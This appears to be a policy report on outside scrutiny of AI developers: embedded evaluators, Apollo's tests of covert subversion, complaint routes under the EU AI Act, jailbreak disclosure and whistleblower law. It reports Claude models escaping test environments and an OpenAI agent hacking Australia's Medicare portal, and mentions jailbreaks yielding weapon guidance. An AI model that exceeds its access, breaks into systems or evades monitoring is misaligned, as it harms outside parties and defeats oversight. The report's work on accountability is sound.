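Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025 they announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps companies adopt Claude models. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. The open letter on embedded evaluators, published on the day of the announcement, asked for evaluators without such ties.

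In September, Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic expected to name evaluators besides Accenture within weeks, and Accenture will work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. An evaluator would find it harder to quietly overlook a problem if others with different interests were also evaluating the company.

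METR was in talks to take part and would use its own money. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

METR has also begun investigating incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. In METR's recent review of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, but METR approved the final text.

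### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements for assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI describes the assessments as a first phase and sets the scope and access separately for each organisation. In many cases it must also approve each member of the outside team, according to Mother Jones.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. The blogger thezvi quotes them at length. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. They will test four claims:

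1. Training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also decline to provide material for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property.

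Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation vouching for it. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can look for the gap in any logs it can access and publish what it finds. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but it cannot publish the account.

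This stops an assessor from publishing office rumours as fact, but it also gives OpenAI the final say over facts that only its employees can supply, such as why a manager overruled a warning. Readers would at least know from a series of refused attestations that something was in dispute.

Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, Apollo must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive, Boise State Public Radio reported. An employee who thinks a manager is hiding a problem is unlikely to speak up under those rules. By contrast, the monthly visitor to an English children's home may interview any willing member of staff in private.

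METR's first assessment is narrower than Apollo's, but METR has more freedom within it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can choose its priorities and how to search, and will be able to examine relevant checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and testing, and the output of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, which would have covered more. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

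Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which people outside the company have few other ways to learn about. Both organisations intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and include information about how test results affect release decisions.

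Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor has an obvious conflict of interest to disclose when its client has tried to buy it.

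| Evaluator and developer | Time | Subject | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | Six days over three visits | Agents' behaviour around the break-in | Interviews with nine researchers | Full report after redactions, with important ones marked |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring review | Three weeks | System for monitoring agents | Some technical staff | Broad summary; no right to disclose redactions |
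| Faculty at Anthropic | Investment planned over five years | Models, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic says embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees | Terms unsettled in September |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Covert misbehaviour and its detection | Approved staff; OpenAI must know about substantive talks with others | Two reports after redactions; attestation rule |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | First phase covers one training run | Misbehaviour in that run | OpenAI's list of access mentions records, not staff | Findings after redactions |
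| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; about eight more intended in 2027 | OpenAI's alignment tests | Approved researchers | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | During training runs | Models' inner workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work proceeds |

The assessments by Apollo and Transluce end after weeks or months, and OpenAI does not have to arrange more. An English children's home, by contrast, can replace its monthly visitor but must by law have one.

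### Who controls publication

In September, Amodei and OpenAI both endorsed editorial freedom for evaluators. But as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications in contract negotiations, according to two people familiar with the talks. One evaluator told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

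The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could pass secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

Both companies disputed parts of this account:

- Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it already knows control their methods and conclusions as well as what they publish, and it reserves approval for reports by new firms while the two sides build a working relationship.
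- OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

Under Anthropic's answer, the company can block a new evaluator's report. Outside scrutiny matters most in these cases, because a new evaluator has no history of cooperation with the company and so is more likely to write something unwelcome. If Faculty counts as a new firm, its first reports will need Anthropic's approval.

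OpenAI's answer depends on what it considers confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but what a company regards as a trade secret often overlaps with what an outsider needs to judge a risk. For example, the training details missing from the Hugging Face report might help a competitor but also help explain why the model behaved as it did.

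Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator might tone down its own draft to make sure it is invited back. A rule about redactions cannot prevent that, because the developer would not have to delete anything. It would help to give evaluators a fixed term that the developer cannot cut short, and to require the developer to admit a successor chosen by someone else.

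Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejects the argument that intellectual property makes deep access impractical. She pointed out in The Indian Express that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their secrets. The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that access is impossible, but it does not settle how much outsiders should publish of what they learn.

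### Whether this is employee-level access

OpenAI's November terms give assessors much more access than the public has, but far less than an employee. Assessors cannot read the company's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits whom they may speak to. According to Mother Jones, METR said in October that outside investigators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

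Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Soon after OpenAI dismissed him, he wrote that Altman's promise of employee-like access now looked like "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Mikita Balesni, another dismissed safety researcher, said that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He had asked colleagues why, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Both men had fallen out with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

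Another gap, thezvi argues, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Apollo might learn that OpenAI's monitoring would miss a deceptive model, but its assignment does not include checking whether managers ignored a rule in the company's safety framework to release a model on time.

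Starting small is still defensible. OpenAI says no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, said the assessors will have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. A team with one well-defined question can also make more progress in six weeks than one that has to examine everything. Nathan Calvin, who criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow, still considers the four collaborations reasonable if they lead to broader ones.

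The summer's experience partly supports this argument. The Hugging Face investigators began with two days and a selective set of transcripts, said what was missing, and ended with six days and a nearly complete set. The monitoring review found vulnerabilities despite its restrictions. But OpenAI widened access for the Hugging Face team during a public crisis, when refusing would have looked bad, and it may grant less access in ordinary circumstances.

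A pilot is more convincing if the developer commits to what comes next. Transluce's second assessment has a rough date and a promise of broader access, but it remains an intention. The programme would be much closer to what Altman promised if the developer committed to dated follow-up assessments with broader access for all four assessors, and let them read internal messages and speak privately with any willing employee.

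### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document lists four safety measures, including independent evaluation, but Reuters noted that it contains no rules for conducting the evaluations. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds that plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

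Members of the administration's AI task force met company representatives on 3 December to set dates. The White House named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to CNA (2026), the milestones are:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced how it will introduce controls that monitor alignment, including against models entering systems unexpectedly |
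| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Convened an independent committee of its board to review compliance with the accord |

The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting by its deadline. The board committee is also a first-party check, even if its members are independent of management. None of the milestones CNA lists defines an external auditor, gives one a right to any information, or requires anyone to publish the results. One company could hire an accounting firm to read its policies, another could let specialists examine its unreleased models, and both could claim to have met the deadline.

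The accord calls for an auditor at Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, but not for the employee-like access that Altman promised. The Decoder reported that Google and Meta both gave METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*. That exercise compared several companies over a limited period, and neither Google nor Meta had to keep METR on afterwards.

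The accord is voluntary and creates no legal penalty, though Trump has called it "morally binding". No agency can fine a company for breaking it by hiring an auditor in March instead of December, or by ending an evaluator's access after a critical draft. A company that falsely told the public it had kept its promises might face a claim under consumer protection law, since California's suit against OpenAI already alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety work. A company that openly abandoned the accord would not risk such a claim. Until the Illinois audit begins in 2028 or Congress acts, American developers can largely decide whether outside evaluators get in and how long they stay.

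## Complaints from users, researchers and people harmed

Auditors and embedded evaluators mostly look for problems that somebody already suspects. People who complain can report problems that nobody thought to look for, because they have run into them. But a company that judges complaints about itself has an obvious reason to dismiss them. Complaint handling is impartial, and worth a complainant's time, if it passes six tests:

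1. The person who decides is independent of the company.
2. That person can obtain the company's records, since complainants seldom have the evidence themselves.
3. The complainant gets reasons, and so can point out a mistake.
4. A deadline stops the company from waiting until the complainant gives up.
5. A complainant who is right gets a remedy, such as a refund, a correction or a restored account.
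6. Somebody publishes the patterns, so that 50 people with the same complaint don't each look like the only one.

England's care ombudsman does well on most of these, although it can only recommend a remedy.

### What users can do

Users normally start with the company, the only party that can fix its model or restore an account. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes trying the options in Google's AI products. A thumbs-down button lets users label a response as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and cannot track what happens next. A form for reporting illegal content carries a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Google may learn something from counting the clicks, but these options fail all six tests for a complainant.

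American users can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission or their state's attorney general. Both are independent of the company and can demand its records. The Commission uses complaints to find patterns and choose targets, but it does not resolve individual disputes. Attorneys general choose their own cases, though some of their offices will forward a complaint to the company and ask for a reply. If an AI agent deletes a shopkeeper's accounts, her complaint might help the state build a case without getting her anything. The state frontier AI laws let her report a critical safety incident, but lost accounts would not qualify, and the laws don't guarantee an answer to people who report.

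People harmed by a model they never used have a harder time complaining than users do. A patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack has no account with the developer and may not know which model the attacker used. He could sue, and a court can order the developer to hand over documents and pay damages. But he would need some evidence to start with, and probably a lawyer.

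### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act offers three formal routes for different people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the three articles that set out these routes kept their wording, but other amendments changed who handles some complaints.

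| | Article 85 | Article 89 | Article 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | A company that builds an AI system on another company's model | The EU's scientific panel of independent experts |
| Who acts on it | A national market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for most developers' own products | The AI Office | The AI Office |
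| What it can achieve | An investigation of an AI system | An investigation of a model's developer | An investigation of a model that may pose a risk across the EU |
| What the sender is owed | The authority must take the complaint into account | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

A market surveillance authority polices products on sale in its country. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that people and organisations can complain to one without a specific interest in the case. A charity could therefore complain on behalf of users who don't know their rights. But Article 85 of the Act sets no deadline, doesn't require the authority to explain its decision and gives the complainant no remedy. The EU's data protection law is stronger, because people can go to court if the data protection authority hasn't told them within three months how their complaint is progressing.

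The European Commission's *Recital 170* explains that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights an AI system harms. That is a reasonable argument against paying compensation through a market regulator, but it doesn't explain why the regulator doesn't have to tell complainants what it decided.

Article 85 is also poorly suited to complaints about developers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the duties that apply to the model itself, such as testing it for systemic risk. If someone in France believes that a developer skipped those tests, the French authority can ask the Commission to use its powers only if the authority needs this for its own work. That person can write to the AI Office directly, but no article of the Act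 gives the letter the status of a complaint.

The July amendments partly close this gap. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT, and it can act on Article 85 complaints about them. It can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations. If a developer refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions when it finds a breach or makes a developer's promises binding.

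A complaint about a chatbot can therefore reach the AI Office, an independent body with strong powers to obtain evidence, but the Office doesn't have to use them. If a national authority formally asks the Office to act, it must tell the authority within four months whether it will and, if not, why. The authority doesn't have to pass this answer on to the person who complained. An EU resident could take an unanswered complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but has no power over the developer.

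Complainants also have few rules to rely on for now. The main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems in certain regulated products. The bans on certain AI practices already apply, and Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* puts the maximum fine for breaking them at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU's budget, so a successful complainant gets none of the money.

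Companies that build on a model have a better route, because they can complain under Article 89 to the office that enforces the rules for that model. For example, a firm that makes a note-taking tool for doctors might find that the developer's documentation leaves out known weaknesses in the model. To complain, the firm has to name a contact at the developer, describe the facts, and explain which provision it thinks the developer broke and why. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and require changes. But Article 89 does not stop the developer from ending the firm's contract afterwards, so a firm with only one supplier may prefer not to complain.

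Article 90 lets the scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information. Panel members must be independent of developers and publish their interests, but the Commission chooses them and decides whether to act. An outside expert with the same concern can only try to persuade the panel to raise it.

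### Researchers who find flaws

Researchers often look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Finding one requires trying to make the model do something harmful, which developers' terms of service usually forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or appeal, and that some researchers feared lawsuits. Their account of how this discourages research came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it is good evidence of what researchers feared but doesn't show how often companies punished them.

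Researchers asked developers for two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against people who do research in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts. Because a criminal could pretend to be a researcher, the researchers suggested that trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for accounts, or that companies offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vouching is more impartial because someone outside the company decides who counts as a researcher. More than 200 researchers supported the idea in an open letter, according to ReadWrite.

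Protecting researchers from bans doesn't ensure that anyone will fix the flaws they find. In 2025 Longpre and more than 30 other researchers proposed coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher warns the affected companies first and publishes later. Their plan included a standard report form and good-faith rules, such as not harming users and protecting their privacy (Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*). AI companies would also give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to make flaws public (MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*).

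Many companies still have no channel for receiving reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found no disclosure policy, bug bounty or security contact at 96 AI vendors. Another seven, including Tripadvisor, refused reports about AI flaws. Tripadvisor uses AI in its products but does not train frontier models.

The largest developers do somewhat better. According to Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the nonprofit FAR.AI, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks in August 2026:

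- Both pay for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the company grades their reports by criteria they cannot see. They need its consent to disclose anything, and at Anthropic this includes flaws it has already fixed.
- Anthropic also accepts reports from anyone about jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing but requires no nondisclosure agreement. Researchers can warn other developers and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.
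- Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever security disclosure programmes they have.

SpaceXAI directs people to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. The company may have acted on his report, but a complainant who gets no explanation cannot tell whether it did.

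Some secrecy is sensible, because criminals can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Software security has long handled this with an embargo of a few months. A permanent ban goes much further, since it can stop a researcher from warning a government, or another developer whose model has the same flaw. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from answering reports, since a record of the warning could help a victim prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a professional interest in more open programmes, but anyone can check the published terms they quote.

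*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a tool that produces a single flaw report for many organisations. A flaw in one model often exists in others, and filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A FLARE-AI report needs as few as six pieces of information, and the tool directs people who find child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities instead of collecting it. When it launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can't make developers respond to the reports they receive.

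### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into non-public files on an Australian government website. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then hacked into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

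OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The case is useful here mainly for examining who could have complained.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Who could have complained | Who could have made OpenAI answer |
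|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opened the files | Nobody outside OpenAI knew | Nobody knew to ask |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach during a review of past agent activity | OpenAI staff who knew of it | An authority with legal powers, if an insider had told one |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Services Australia, after its staff read the email the next day | Police, if they opened a criminal investigation, though they would need American help to get records held in the US |
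| Late September | The prime minister announced the breach | Any member of the public | The privacy commissioner, but only if personal information was involved |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | Members of parliament, on the public's behalf | The committee, though a summons is hard to enforce abroad |

The Australian government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, and at least 30 days after OpenAI recorded it. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). No complaint channel could have helped until then, because the people entitled to use it did not know they had grounds to complain. They needed the developer to tell them, which is the case for mandatory incident reports. Australia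 is considering these, and OpenAI says it would welcome them.

OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public because its staff saw the breach as a technical matter, Kwon said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Services Australia's cybersecurity team noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The agency took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

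Services Australia's own logs gave it some independent evidence of what the agent had done on the server, and its staff began checking OpenAI's account against them. Only OpenAI had the records of why the agent did it and whether it had done the same elsewhere. In the published timeline, Australian officials got their information from OpenAI by asking for it. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI for more context and helped arrange a call with its security team.

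The agency also had reasons to keep the breach quiet. Its head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. The victim of a breach may want secrecy as much as the company that caused it, so neither should have the final say over what the public learns. The public got the timeline in November, when the minister released almost 100 pages of documents after a senator's request.

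At the hearing, OpenAI apologized and promised to notify victims at once, even with partial information. Kwon said that the week before, OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A hearing can embarrass a company into changing its practices, but it doesn't decide a complaint or award a remedy.

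### An ombudsman for AI developers

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU gives users or victims an ombudsman who can investigate a developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar body for researchers, an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year, grade them on a common scale and warn every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish. It would also release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each developer takes to fix them.

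The model for handling complaints is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities in the United States since 1988. A company cannot suppress a vulnerability indefinitely by refusing to cooperate with the center. In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers that grade their own reports to let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the published statistics would include each such decision.

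A clearinghouse would do well on independence and publication, as long as the developers who pay for its bounties don't control it. But it could not demand a developer's records or help a user with an ordinary grievance. An ombudsman with legal powers could do both, although there are three serious objections to the idea.

One problem is the number of complaints. Zhu and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose AI systems every day. If one in 10,000 of 300 million users complained in a year, the ombudsman would receive 30,000 cases. If each caseworker handled 100 cases a year, it would need 300 caseworkers. Sending people to the company first would reduce the number of cases, as it does for complaints about care, and the ombudsman could refuse trivial ones. It could also charge developers a fee for each case it accepts, which would pay for the staff and give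 developers a reason to settle complaints early.

Complaints about vague harms are harder to resolve. A user may say that a chatbot made his depression worse, but his illness could have worsened anyway, and few agreed standards exist for what the chatbot should have said. A care ombudsman can compare a home's conduct with detailed regulations, whereas an AI ombudsman would have to rely largely on the developer's own published policies, which may be weak. But an AI ombudsman would often have better records to work from. A developer often has the whole conversation, the model version and any safety warnings its systems raised, while a care home may have no record of what a nurse said at night.

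An ombudsman could also duplicate the work of the courts, which can already order a developer to produce evidence and pay damages. The two might reach different conclusions about the same event. English law normally keeps the care ombudsman out of disputes that a person could reasonably take to court. The same rule would leave an AI ombudsman with complaints that are too small to justify a lawsuit, such as a wrongful account ban, or that involve no financial loss, such as a safety report that a developer ignored. In most of these cases, complainants can now only ask the company again.

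## Whistleblower law for AI company staff

Some problems are visible only to a company's staff. For weeks after OpenAI recorded the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, only its staff could have reported it. An employee who reports her company to the authorities may lose her job and her unvested shares. Whistleblower laws cannot prevent this, but they let her sue, and they stop the company from enforcing some agreements to stay silent.

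### How a protected report works

Suppose an engineer learns that her company skipped a safety test promised in its published framework. Whether the law protects her if she reports it depends on her job status and on what she reports. Most whistleblower laws protect employees, but only some extend to contractors. Nearly every whistleblower statute covers breaches of at least some laws. Fewer cover a danger that breaks no law, and those that do usually require the danger to be serious and specific.

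Whistleblowers can be protected even if what they report turns out to be wrong. Under a "reasonable belief" rule, they need facts that would persuade a sensible person in their position. Under a "good faith" rule, they generally need only an honest belief in what they report. They also have to tell the right person, usually a superior or a public authority. Few laws protect someone who goes straight to a journalist.

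Retaliation includes dismissal and demotion, and often threats or attempts to stop someone from finding another job. Proving why the company acted is hard because managers seldom write down that they dismissed someone for complaining. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody could prove that one disputed dismissal at OpenAI was retaliation. Some laws therefore make the employer prove that it had another reason. An employee who wins may get her job back, lost pay, damages or legal fees, depending on the law.

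### California

California's SB 53 gives the most protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a developer if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has violated the act's rules on frameworks, transparency and incidents, or that its activities, even if legal, pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to keep them quiet, and this applies even to frontier developers too small to face the act's civil penalties.

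Employees not covered by SB 53 can report violations of law under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that applies to all kinds of employers, but that section does not cover reports of dangers that are legal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as a tiered structure and finds it unclear who counts as a "covered employee". The head of a team that tests models for biological risks is surely covered, but an engineer who trains models and sometimes notices alarming behaviour might have to sue to find out whether they are.

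Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. These channels do not include the Office of Emergency Services, even though developers send their incident reports there. The older law should protect an employee who reports a violation to that office, but an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

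Outside auditors and embedded evaluators are not on the list either. So if an OpenAI engineer tells a visiting Apollo researcher about a lawful but alarming practice and OpenAI punishes her for it, she can't rely on SB 53. This gives staff another reason to be guarded with evaluators, besides the company's rules about whom they may talk to.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month, the company must update the employee who reported on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken, so the channel must let the company reply without knowing who the employee is. Officers and directors receive the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for those accused in a report, who do not receive that one.

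These updates are more than most complainants to an AI company get, but the act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous channel, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who reports a hunch may therefore not be protected if their manager guesses who wrote the report.

If a case reaches court, the employee must prove on the balance of probabilities that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. If it dismissed a safety researcher a month after her report, a vague reference to restructuring would not meet that standard.

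The court can award legal fees to an employee who wins. It can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten colleagues into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. But the act's civil penalties do not cover retaliation, so the employee has to bring the case herself.

The attorney general may pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 does not require the attorney general to investigate or reply. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request, but the attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information about them every year from 2027.

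### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly copied most of California's provisions into its AI safety act, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 already requires the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as going beyond California's approach. Illinois did add an option for covered employees to report to the state's emergency management agency, which also receives incident reports.

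The Illinois AI act lacks California's clauses on the burden of proof, legal fees and temporary court orders. It also states that it creates no private right to sue. On its own, it would give an employee rights but no obvious way to enforce them.

In Illinois, the remedies are in the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* strengthened from January 2025. The act protects any employee who reports what they believe in good faith to be a violation of state or federal law, or a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety. They can report to a government agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member. A researcher whose job does not involve risk assessment can therefore report a danger even if it is lawful and does not threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in property.

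An employee who wins a retaliation case can get reinstatement, back pay with 9% interest, damages of up to $10,000, legal fees and a further $10,000 civil penalty. The attorney general can also investigate, issue subpoenas and sue the employer. Retaliation includes threatening to report an employee or a relative to the immigration authorities, which matters in an industry that recruits worldwide. The employer has a defence if it acted solely for reasons unrelated to the report.

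The AI act added a sentence to this law that bans retaliation against employees for disclosing, in good faith, any violation of the act. Unlike the older provisions, this sentence doesn't specify whom the employee may tell. An employee could argue that it covers a disclosure to a newspaper, but no court has yet decided the question.

The AI act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from freedom-of-information requests, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A court might well read the exemption as the drafters presumably intended, but employees who fear exposure would be better off if the legislature corrected it.

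These protections help only people who can invoke Illinois law. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and engineers who work there will usually have to rely on California's narrower protections.

### New York

New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is broader than SB 53 in some respects. To be protected, an employee needs only a reasonable belief that the employer has broken the law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Senator Jessica Ramos, who sponsored the amendment that widened the law, said it also covers independent contractors (reported in CNYBJ, a central New York business newspaper).

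Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists the remedies added at the same time, including pay for future lost earnings, punitive damages and a $10,000 civil penalty. Whistleblowers have two years to sue and can ask for a jury trial. They normally have to make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. New York's basic protection is strong, but it doesn't require employers to provide an anonymous channel or monthly updates, and RAISE left out these useful requirements too.

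### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. EU governments had to write the directive into national law, so remedies vary between countries. The directive protects employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed people, shareholders and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without openly violating them.

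Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but people can go straight to an authority. The company or authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, although an authority can take six months in justified cases. People can go public if they get no appropriate response in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

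A whistleblower who sues must show that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had proper grounds. This is easier for her than in California, where she must first establish a link between her report and the harm.

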